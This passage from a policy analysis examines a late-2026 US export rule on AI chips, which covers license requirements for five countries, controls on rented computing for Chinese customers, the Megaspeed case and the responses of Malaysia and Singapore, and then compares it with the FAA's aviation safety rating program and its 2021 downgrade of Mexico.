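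Buyers based in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the seller reports the transactions to BIS. According to Queiroz, the seller reports monthly and lists the equipment, its computing power, the quantities and everyone involved. No other country's companies get this exemption. If Microsoft and a German cloud company each want 10,000 H100s for neighboring sites in Johor, Microsoft's supplier files reports, while the German company's supplier applies for a license. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, both companies could have applied for universal approval.

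The exemption suggests that BIS worries more about who the buyer is than about careless customs officers, who would be as likely to let a server stolen from Microsoft's building leave Malaysia as one stolen next door. An American parent company has to answer to American courts, and the monthly reports would give investigators a record to check.

Small buyers are worse off than they would have been under the tiers. A Brazilian university could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS repealed that exception. Larger buyers have lost some certainty, because BIS also repealed the country allocation, which set how many chips a country could license, and the presumption of approval that went with it.

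The list also affects companies that design chips. Foundries must still presume that an advanced chip is in the most tightly controlled class, but BIS has removed some of the ways to rebut this when the designer is in a country where AI chips require a license. All five listed countries are in that group. The change makes it harder to use a front company in Singapore to have chips made in Taiwan, the kind of gap Chris McGuire had pointed out.

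According to Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect the day it was published, with a 30-day grace period for some shipments already in transit. BIS also gave 90 days to data centers already serving Chinese customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly reports that the 90 days are for companies with pending sales to get licenses.

### The reasons BIS gave for choosing the five

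BIS described the five countries as having a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion in its summary and an "unacceptable" risk a few pages later. These are different standards, since twice the normal risk could still be acceptable if the normal risk is tiny. BIS did not say what a normal risk is or how it measured any country's risk.

It also gave the same reason for all five. Queiroz looked for evidence about Brazil and found a general concern that controlled equipment was reaching sensitive companies and countries without permission, but no named Brazilian company and no case of diversion in Brazil. He concluded that the listing was preventive. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complains that the rule "never explains why" Brazil belongs with four Southeast Asian hubs.

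The Brazilian Report guesses that BIS listed Brazil because of a project at Pecém, a port in the country's northeast where TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, plans a large data center. This is plausible. If a Brazilian company bought the chips and rented them to TikTok, the headquarters test would not cover the purchase, because the buyer would be Brazilian, but listing Brazil gives BIS a say over those chips. Still, one data center is a poor reason to require licenses for a whole country. BIS could instead have written to the project's suppliers, as the Commerce Department had done when it told Nvidia that sales to Chinese subsidiaries needed a license.

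There is more public evidence about Southeast Asia. In November 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against four people accused of sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, including 400 A100s, the model before the H100. Washington was already suspicious of both countries. *US Reportedly Mulling Over AI Chip Export Curbs On Malaysia And Thailand* (Kamel, 2025) relays a July 2025 Bloomberg report on a draft rule that would have restricted chip sales to them. Malaysia's chip imports had risen sharply by then, but that is weak evidence of smuggling because Oracle and other foreign companies were building data centers there that needed chips. To detect smuggling, investigators would have to compare the number of chips imported with the number running in Malaysian data centers.

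The 2025 draft was less strict in some ways. It would have let companies from the US and some allied countries keep shipping without a license for a limited time, and it included waivers for chip packaging, much of which takes place in Southeast Asia. The final rule kept the temporary exemption only for American companies. It also added Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, and BIS did not explain what had changed in those three countries since the draft.

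### Getting on the list, and getting off it

The Secretary of Commerce can add any other country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy have no part in this consultation. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, describes the secretary's discretion as "wide".

In its summary of the rule, BIS explained how countries can join the list but mentioned no procedure for leaving it. It didn't specify what laws or level of inspections would bring the risk back to normal. The five governments can send comments by 19 January 2027, like anyone else, or negotiate, which is how the UAE got its better rating in July 2026.

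Countries that are not on the list also received a warning. The Commerce Department will watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and will consider:

- import restrictions
- new license requirements for advanced chips
- "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime"
- putting the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List, or temporarily banning exports to them

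The last of these punishes only those who took part, while the others affect everyone in the country. Import restrictions, for example, could hurt a Thai furniture maker with no connection to AI chips. BIS did not explain what downgrading would involve, but it could presumably mean removing a country from a partner group such as A:5, which would affect many goods besides chips.

The word "tolerate" at least concerns something a government does, but it could mean either refusing to prosecute a known smuggler or having no law against reselling a controlled server. The October 2022 rule, which concerned governments that obstruct end-use checks, was clearer.

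### The control on rented computing power

BIS made the delivery of chips to a data center depend on whom the data center serves, rather than simply reversing its 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity is not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the change as narrowing that opinion without overturning it.

A seller now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there. The volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP:

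12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

For B200s, the limit is 333 chips. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights. The threshold is high enough for ordinary business use and for training small models, but too low for training a leading model in a useful time.

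An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between two of its sites. BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If a company in Frankfurt and its linked site in Warsaw each provide 400 H100s to the same Chinese developer, the total is 800 and the control applies. It is harder to catch a developer that uses separate operators. If it rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies, it has 7,000 chips and every supplier is under the limit. Training one large model across ten unconnected sites is difficult, but a developer can easily use them to run a finished model for its customers.

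The control also applies after the chips are delivered. Suppose a Thai operator gets a license for 5,000 H100s to serve Thai banks and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. Although the chips have not moved, whoever owns or runs the data center must get a new license for the change of use. The EAR normally exempt many foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but sellers cannot use that exemption here, so chips built into a foreign server are still controlled.

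Operators must investigate who owns their customers and whether a middleman is renting on someone else's behalf. Queiroz points out that this requirement could cover an apparently independent company that trains a model for a Chinese one. The new rule is more specific about tracing ownership than the security conditions of January 2025, but a dishonest customer can still supply false documents.

BIS will review applications case by case. Its policy on deliveries is stricter, since it presumes it will deny the most powerful chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary. BIS could therefore let a Malaysian data center rent H100s to a company that it would not allow to own them.

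### Recommender systems and existing customers

The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which video comes next on a social network. BIS argues that these do not pose the same threat to national security as training advanced AI models. That is a reasonable view of the programs, but the exception is hard to enforce because recommender systems and AI training can run on the same chips. A data center would have to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

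The exception covers only the control on rented computing power. A Brazilian company buying chips to run TikTok's recommendations would still need a license because the chips are going to Brazil. The two controls work together like this when a buyer wants 10,000 H100s:

| Buyer and site | Main customers | License now? |
|---|---|---|
| German company, Frankfurt | German companies | No |
| German company, Frankfurt | Chinese AI developer renting 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
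| German company, Frankfurt | Chinese retailer renting 1,000 H100s for recommendations | No |
| Malaysian company, Johor | Malaysian companies | Yes, because of the country |
| Malaysian company, Johor | Chinese retailer renting 1,000 H100s for recommendations | Yes, because of the country |
| Microsoft, Johor | Malaysian companies | No, with monthly reports |
| Microsoft, Johor | Chinese AI developer renting 1,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |

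Data centers that were already providing more than 12 million TPP to such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. BIS warns that those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable". The operators have grounds to object, since they received their chips before the rule existed and BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 supported them. They may comply anyway, because few data centers can do without the next generation of Nvidia chips.

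### Megaspeed

The most prominent case of suspected diversion involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that split off from a Chinese games company. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no sign of diversion.

Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion, according to reports that Johnson cites, and some of the chips may have gone to China. A server with eight recent Nvidia chips costs roughly $300,000 to $500,000, so $12 billion would buy about 190,000 to 320,000 chips. That is the most that could have gone to China, and no one has published evidence of how many did.

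Whether Megaspeed broke the rules depends on facts still in dispute. Shipping the chips to China would have required a license, and so would selling them to Megaspeed if its ultimate parent was Chinese. Renting them to Chinese customers from a data center in Southeast Asia was generally legal. Under the new rule, a company like Megaspeed needs a license to receive chips in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia unless its ultimate parent is American. Any company also needs a license for large rentals to Chinese customers. BIS would no longer have to prove that the real owner was Chinese to stop a sale.

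Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including his ties to an associate at Megaspeed. BIS issued the rule days later. The resignation may have affected the timing, but it cannot have been the reason for the rule, because the rule is 132 pages long and two of its five countries were in a draft 16 months earlier. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. On 3 December he told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

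### How many chips have been diverted

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. No one can count smuggled chips directly, so such estimates depend on reported deals and assumptions about how many go unreported. If all 140,000 chips had been H100s, their total TPP would have been 2.2 billion, nearly three times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a Tier 2 country license over three years. At the low end, the total would have been about a fifth of that allowance.

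The chip industry source who spoke to Reuters in 2026 also mentioned hundreds of thousands of chips, but these were sold to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. Adding that figure to the CNAS estimate would be a mistake because the two cover different periods and could both count a chip that was sold to a subsidiary abroad and then smuggled into China. Rented chips belong in neither figure because they stay where they are.

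These estimates are good evidence that diversion is large enough to deserve new controls. They don't help much in choosing countries, because they cover where the chips ended up, not how many passed through each country on the way. Even if the CNAS figure is right, it doesn't show whether Brazil is a bigger risk than India or Türkiye, which are not on the list.

### Support and criticism

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule the day it came out. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" and argued that China had exploited gaps in the export controls for years. The announcement is about remote access and does not mention the five countries.

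The remote access control is also the easiest part to defend. BIS calls it a "logical extension" of the existing controls, and it is right that refusing to sell a company 10,000 chips achieves little if the company can rent the same chips elsewhere. Because the control applies everywhere, a German data center and a Malaysian one face the same limit on what they can rent to Chinese customers, and BIS did not need to rate either country to write it.

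That weakens the case for the country list. If BIS can restrict large rentals to Chinese companies anywhere, and already requires a license to sell to their subsidiaries anywhere, the list mainly adds protection against buyers who lie about who they are or resell the chips. Those risks are real, and a license application lets officials examine the buyer before the chips leave. Smugglers can still move to a country that is not on the list. The secretary can respond by adding countries, but that power leaves buyers in countries that need no license today unsure whether theirs will be added.

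Brazilian critics object most to the advantage for American companies. According to Queiroz, Brazil created an incentive program called Redata to attract data centers, but a Brazilian investor may now need the US government's permission where an American competitor does not. The Brazilian government also plans to spend about one billion reais (very roughly $200 million) on computing at its national scientific computing laboratory, which could require thousands of advanced chips. The rule makes no exception for public institutions, so the laboratory could still have to wait for a license after choosing a supplier and securing the money.

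The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted the rule, an unusual admission for an agency to make about its own regulation. BIS did not ask for comments before the rule took effect. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, and that the Commerce Department relied on its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Advance notice would have given Chinese companies months to stock up on chips in Johor, but without it Brazil had no chance to ask for the evidence before its companies needed licenses.

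## Have the rated countries changed their own controls?

Listing a country lets BIS stop individual shipments. It may also lead that country's government to tighten its own controls, which is what the FAA hopes a poor aviation rating will do. Local controls could do more against smuggling because Malaysian customs officers, unlike American officials, can open a crate in Johor at will.

Malaysia is the best test so far. It began controlling exports of AI chips 16 months before BIS listed it.

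### Malaysia's directive of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry introduced controls on advanced AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. The chips were not on Malaysia's list of controlled goods, so the ministry relied on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers unlisted goods with possible military uses.

Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, the exporter emails a form to the ministry at least 30 days before a shipment, and the ministry decides whether the shipment needs a permit. The exporter must describe the chips, the route and the end user, and disclose whether the end user is a military body or under sanctions. If the shipment needs an American reexport license, the exporter attaches it. The same steps apply to chips that only change ships or planes in Malaysia, and to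 chips in the country's free trade zones.

The ministry took its definitions almost word for word from BIS, and the Malaysian code, 3U090, differs from the American 3A090 by one letter. Malaysia also uses the American thresholds for total processing performance and performance density, and the same formulas for calculating them, so an exporter who has classified a chip for BIS has little extra work to do.

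A company that knowingly breaks the rules faces a fine of up to RM20 million, about $5 million. That would buy roughly 10 to 17 servers with eight recent Nvidia chips each, so a large smuggling operation could treat the fine as a business expense. The prison terms are a stronger deterrent. Individuals face up to ten years if they act knowingly and up to five if they don't.

US pressure very plausibly caused the directive. In February 2025, Singapore brought charges in a case involving servers sent to Malaysia. The next month Malaysia's then trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, promised "necessary action" against any Malaysian companies involved, but also asked why the chips had left Singapore, according to WorldECR's *Singapore warns against chip export control circumvention amid regional concerns* (2025). Malaysia issued its directive in July, the same month Bloomberg reported on the draft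 US restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand. The smuggling allegations might have led to some control anyway, but they do not explain why Malaysia adopted American thresholds and asked for American licenses.

BIS never issued the 2025 draft, so the directive may have delayed US action on Malaysia. BIS still put Malaysia on the November 2026 list, and gave the same reason as it did for four countries that were not known to have taken this step.

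### Malaysia after the listing

Malaysia started checking for illegal reexports shortly before BIS announced its rule. In early November 2026, reports about Nvidia's chief executive and an associate at Megaspeed, a Singapore company, drew attention to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. On 10 November the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because Malaysia had no "credible evidence" against it and no formal request from another government. Three days later his ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

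New evidence does not seem to explain the change. On the day of the ministry's statement, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was still no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia. But the government was expecting new American controls.

BIS announced the rule on 16 November, three days before it took effect, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). On 18 November, Johari said Malaysia was asking Washington to clarify the license requirements and the limits on serving third parties. Malaysia would tell all 117 approved data center projects to comply once it had official details, Malaysiakini reported in *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

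The next day, deputy minister Sim Tze Tzin told parliament that Malaysia would review past reexports under its own law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). That limits the review because Malaysia had no permit requirement for these chips before July 2025. Someone who sent a server to China in 2024 may have broken American law but not Malaysian law.

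On 24 November, Malaysia responded within hours of BIS putting Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) describes the response as an order to data centers to stop doing business with the seven companies. The ministry's own statement, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News's *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, was milder. The ministry said the country's investment authority would notify operators of the listing, "advising them not to host" the companies or provide services to them.

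The ministry also disputed part of the American list, recognizing only two of the three companies that BIS had listed under Malaysia. The third, PT Megaspeed International, is an Indonesian subsidiary, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Unless BIS had a Malaysian address for it, the mistake suggests that American officials had not checked the entries with their Malaysian counterparts.

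On 1 December, Johari asked the United States for the names of the companies importing Nvidia chips into Malaysia. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026) quotes him telling parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He wanted to put the importers in a registry and monitor whether their chips were later shipped elsewhere.

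Anwar said the same day that Malaysia would enforce its export laws but would not accept conditions that kept China or other countries from investing and producing chips there.

### Singapore's advisory and prosecutions

Singapore has relied on fraud law more than on export controls. In February 2025 it charged three men with lying about who would use servers bought from American suppliers. Investigators found that servers from Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, had gone to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

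Singapore's own export controls mainly follow international agreements and United Nations sanctions, but it can prosecute without adopting the American chip rules because the alleged crime is lying to the supplier. If the supplier knows where the servers are really going, however, there may be no fraud to prosecute.

On 4 April 2025, Singapore Customs and the trade ministry published a joint advisory warning companies not to use their connection with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. They encouraged companies to check their customers and watch for odd shipping routes, but did not introduce a permit like the one Malaysia created three months later.

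The criminal case has since grown. ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a fourth person in April 2026 and added fraud and money laundering charges in July. They also charged four companies, and authorities seized assets worth S$56 million (over $40 million). None of the four people had entered a plea by then, more than 16 months after the first charges.

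On 13 November 2026, a fifth person faced 41 charges over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight AI chips, that would be about 7,300 chips, or 5 percent of the CNAS think tank's middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024. A successful prosecution on this scale would therefore address only a small part of the smuggling.

American pressure probably influenced the timing of Singapore's first steps. The February charges followed a US investigation, in which Singapore had been mentioned, into whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. Singapore was also in Tier 2 when it issued the advisory, six weeks before exporters were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. The two agencies wrote that they wanted to "support continued access to leading edge technology for legitimate companies".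 It is harder to attribute these steps to the country rating itself, because Tier 2 countries had no procedure for moving up and the investigation was a more immediate threat to Singapore's reputation.

Singapore was more accommodating than Malaysia after the November 2026 listing. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). That offer addresses the concern behind the 2022 rule on end-use checks.

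Wong also said most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go on to other countries, as CNA reports in *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026). If so, checks inside Singapore would miss most of the chips in its sales figures.

### Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the UAE

In Thailand, the first reactions were about costs. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that data centers might become more expensive and that American cloud companies could gain an advantage from their license exemption. Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reported that the central bank expected a limited impact but attached conditions to that forecast. The draft rule named both Thailand and Malaysia in July 2025, so both countries had the same warning, and Malaysia's directive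 was not the only possible response.

Indonesia and Brazil were not in the 2025 draft and had no comparable warning. It is too early to judge either government, because changing export controls usually takes longer than the two weeks between the rule and the beginning of December.

In the United Arab Emirates, the clearest changes have come from one company, G42, which has introduced a customer-tracking system and discussed a sale to American owners. American pressure almost certainly contributed to both, since G42's license-free access depends on BIS and expires in April 2027. Malaysia's government, by contrast, had no published target it could have met to stay off the list.

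### What host governments lack

A government can enforce only its own laws, and these cover much less than the American rules do. The table shows what a Malaysian company needs for a batch of 1,000 H100s:

| Transaction | American license? | Malaysian approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Importing the chips | Yes | No |
| Selling them to another Malaysian company | Yes | No |
| Renting them to a Chinese AI developer | Yes | No |
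| Shipping them to China | Yes | Notice 30 days ahead, and a permit if the ministry requires one |

Malaysia's controls begin when chips are about to leave the country, and they require exporters to give notice, which smugglers are unlikely to do. To notice that chips are missing, officials would need to know how many arrived and who bought them. Malaysia could solve part of this problem itself by also requiring importers to register.

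It also has little information on rented computing power. Malaysian data centers do not have to disclose their customers, although Teoh cites industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia's terms are stricter than Malaysian law, requiring its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to at most 49 percent of their services. But a partner could stay under that limit and still rent a Chinese developer far more than the 758 H100s at which BIS now requires a license.

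Fulcrum's *Will Southeast Asian Countries Pass the US’ Heightened Export Controls?* noted in early 2025 that several Southeast Asian countries had no export control law, and recommended adopting one so that companies would know what they could trade. Without such a law, customs officers may have no legal grounds to stop a server from leaving the country, even if its American license forbids it.

Host governments also depend on the United States for evidence. On 12 November 2026, Singapore's authorities complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts during a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. American officials may have held back for a reason, such as protecting their own investigation. But BIS now receives license applications and monthly reports that identify buyers in all five countries, so it will have much of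 the information Johari requested.

### Investment and Chinese chips

The uncertainty has already affected investment in Malaysia, which has more than half of the data center capacity under construction in a group of Southeast Asian countries that includes Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. They spoke before BIS announced the rule, so their estimate reflects fear of new controls and the Megaspeed scandal, not the rule itself. In the same week, YTL Power, whose parent company is one of Nvidia's cloud partners, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion (about $1.3 billion), as investors worried about its business with Megaspeed.

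Official investment figures do not cover this period yet. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Teoh's figure for the first half is RM95.8 billion. If the two figures cover the same kinds of project, approvals had already slowed to about RM28 billion in the third quarter, from an average of RM48 billion in each of the first two. A further fall would therefore not necessarily be caused by the rule.

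Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital had "become more selective" but had not fled. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project thought that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. But he also said that operators had reserved electricity well ahead of demand to lock in the price, so some of those projects were speculative from the start.

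The wider region's exposure is uncertain. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the share of Southeast Asian data center capacity linked to China between 32 and 63 percent. If the higher figure is right, most of the region's operators would have to find new customers or apply for licenses, unless their Chinese customers rent only small amounts or use the chips for recommender systems.

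Operators could also try to keep their Chinese customers by buying Chinese chips. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes the choice between American and Chinese technology as one of two dilemmas for Southeast Asia; the other is how to prevent diversion. Anwar has refused to shut out Chinese investment, which leaves this option open but doesn't show that Malaysian data centers are switching to Chinese chips. Switching would also be legally risky, because BIS warned about Huawei's Ascend chips in May 2025.

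## How does the US aviation regulator rate other countries, and why have its ratings been called political?

Malaysia had no published target to meet, but governments whose airlines want to fly to the United States have had one for more than thirty years. The FAA uses its International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) program to check whether these governments supervise their airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. It puts governments that meet the standards in Category 1 and those that don't in Category 2.

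The FAA rates countries against a published standard, but its ratings have still drawn suspicion. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexico's president argued that the decision would benefit American airlines.

### Origins, and the three original categories

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. At a House hearing in June 1991, members of Congress questioned whether foreign governments could supervise their airlines that flew to the United States. According to a 1992 GAO report, the FAA announced a program at the hearing to check whether they could. It formally set up IASA in August 1992.

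About two-thirds of the aviation authorities in the initial assessments were not meeting their duties under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024), a notice proposing changes to the program. In September 1994 the FAA decided to make its ratings public. A month later it had finished assessing 30 governments, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1994).

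The FAA at first used three ratings: Category I (acceptable), Category II (conditional) and Category III (unacceptable). Countries in Categories II and III had failed the same test, although the names suggested that Category II countries had done better. The FAA normally put a country that failed in Category II if its airlines were already flying to the United States at the time of the assessment, and in Category III if they were not.

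The FAA merged the two categories in May 2000. It explained in *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2000) that the old labels had created a "misimpression" about how far each country complied. It kept the distinction in a less visible form by adding an asterisk to the Category 2 rating of countries with no flights to the United States.

### What the inspectors look for

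IASA rates the government, not the airline. The FAA reviews how a country licenses aviation personnel, supervises flight operations and makes sure that aircraft are fit to fly. Its inspectors use a public checklist based on what ICAO calls the eight critical elements of safety oversight, which the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, an overview of the process, sets out. In plain terms, a government needs:

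- a basic aviation law
- detailed operating regulations
- an aviation authority that can carry out its functions
- qualified and trained technical staff
- technical guidance and tools for those staff
- a working system for licensing and certification
- continuing surveillance of the airlines it has approved
- a way to resolve safety problems

To get into Category 1, a country must meet the standards for all eight. If it fails any of them, it goes into Category 2, so a government with good laws but too few trained inspectors gets the same rating as one with no aviation law. The rating is simple for passengers to read, but it doesn't show how serious a country's problems are.

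IASA covers only flights to and from the United States and flights that carry an American airline's code. The FAA's inspectors look at a country's other flights only to judge how its aviation authority supervises those two kinds. IASA does not cover airports, aviation security or air traffic control.

### From an application to a rating

An assessment usually begins when an airline applies to fly to the United States. The Department of Transportation, which issues the permits, asks the FAA whether the airline's home authority can supervise it properly. The FAA then normally sends a team to the country for about a week, including safety inspectors and a lawyer who specializes in international aviation. Kazakhstan, for instance, must pass an assessment before Air Astana can fly its own planes to the United States. *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System* (Comoglio, 2026) reports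 that the FAA finished a five-day visit to Kazakhstan in the fall of 2026.

The team writes a detailed report, which the FAA shares with the foreign authority and other US officials. If the country passes, the FAA recommends approval to the Department of Transportation. If not, the FAA asks for "final discussions", where the authority can present its plans to fix the problems.

According to the FAA's 2024 notice, inspectors brief the country's aviation authority orally before the assessment ends, then give it written findings. Final discussions take place at least 15 days after the authority receives those findings, and the FAA must start them within 90 days of notifying it of a failure. The country gets a Category 2 rating only if it still has not corrected the problems after the discussions. In an emergency, the FAA can act before any of these steps.

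The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) lets the agency supplement or replace its own assessment with information from other reliable sources. The agency can therefore rate a country its inspectors cannot enter, but that country's government then has less chance to show them its records and staff.

The FAA can also reassess a country whenever it has reason to believe the country no longer meets the standards. The 2024 notice mentions a "risk assessment process" for choosing countries without describing it. A government can therefore look up what the inspectors will ask, but not what would prompt them to visit.

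### What a Category 2 rating costs

The limits depend on whether a country's airlines already fly to the United States, as the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* explain:

| | Category 1 | Category 2, already flying to the US | Category 2, not yet flying to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing flights | Allowed | Allowed at current levels, with closer FAA surveillance | None to protect |
| New flights with the airline's own planes and crews | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
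| New flights with a plane and crew leased from an approved airline | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The leasing exception makes sense because the FAA is rating a country's aviation authority. If an airline from a Category 2 country rents a plane and crew from an American airline, the FAA supervises that crew, so the weakness of the home country's authority matters less. A properly supervised airline from a Category 1 country can also supply the plane and crew if it has permission to fly to the United States.

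The rule for existing flights is harder to defend on safety grounds. If a government cannot supervise its airlines, their existing flights are as much of a concern as new ones. But stopping existing flights at once would strand passengers and badly damage the airlines, and the FAA can watch a fixed number of flights more closely. The FAA writes the restrictions into each airline's operations specifications, the document that sets the terms on which the airline may fly to the United States. The FAA (2025) gave its inspectors sample text for these restrictions.

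Category 2 also affects code-sharing, in which one airline sells seats under its own name on another's flight. According to the FAA's overview, existing code-shares are frozen at their current level. In Mexico's case, however, American airlines had to stop selling seats under their own names on Mexican airlines' flights. A foreign airline can therefore lose American passengers even on a route within its own country, such as a connection from Mexico City to Oaxaca.

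### Who is in each category

The FAA's list of ratings dated 18 April 2025, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), has 84 entries. Eighty are in Category 1, and the four in Category 2 are Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of six Eastern Caribbean countries that share one aviation authority. The FAA had not posted a newer list by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FAA’s Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026).

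Most of the world's countries are not on the list. The FAA can remove a country after four years if its airlines do not fly to the United States or carry an American airline's code, and its aviation authority has little contact with the FAA. Indonesia, which the FAA upgraded to Category 1 in 2016, is no longer listed, presumably for this reason.

In its 2024 notice, the FAA proposed cutting the four-year period to two years. It argued that an old Category 1 rating could give travelers "a false sense of safety", while an old Category 2 rating could unfairly penalize a country that no one had reassessed since.

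The FAA also proposed a new rating, Category 1\*, for Category 1 countries it had notified of a reassessment because of possible problems. The asterisk would warn passengers before inspectors had reached any conclusion. An airline could lose bookings even if its government later passed, which would make the choice of which countries to reassess more contentious. The April 2025 list does not use the new rating.

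### Mexico, 2021 to 2023

The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021, after a review that ran from October 2020 to February 2021. It said that Mexico's aviation agency did not meet ICAO's minimum standards in several areas, but it did not specify them. It had downgraded Mexico once before, for four months in 2010.

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador said Mexico had met the requirements, and suggested that the downgrade would help American airlines and hurt Mexican ones. He was largely right about the effect on competition. As passengers returned after the pandemic, American airlines could add flights between the two countries, but Mexican airlines could not.

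Mexican airlines' losses from this are hard to put in a single figure because most came from flights they never started. Some airlines could partly work around the restriction. The low-cost airline Volaris had a subsidiary in El Salvador, a Category 1 country, which could still open routes from there to the United States. But the subsidiary could not replace flights from Mexico, where most of Volaris's passengers were.

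The effect on competition is weak evidence of a commercial motive, since downgrading any country with busy US routes would have had a similar result. US airlines' interests were also divided. The downgrade took business from Delta, which owned a large stake in Aeromexico and had been selling seats on its flights, and helped competitors such as United.

In its defense, the FAA says it was applying ICAO's standards, not its own regulations. It also helped Mexico meet those standards, sending experts several times over two years under technical assistance agreements, according to AviTrader's *FAA reinstates Mexico’s category 1 aviation safety rating*. In the spring of 2023, Mexico's Congress amended the country's aviation laws to strengthen the agency, which the government presented as necessary to regain Category 1. The FAA restored the rating that September, after nearly 28 months by AirInsight's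 count.

The technical help makes López Obrador's suspicion less plausible, because an agency trying to hold back Mexican airlines would have little reason to send experts to speed up their return. But the FAA had not published its findings, so Mexican airlines and passengers could not judge whether the failures justified more than two years of restrictions. They had to trust either the US or the Mexican government, and each stood to gain from having its account believed.

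### Checking the FAA against ICAO

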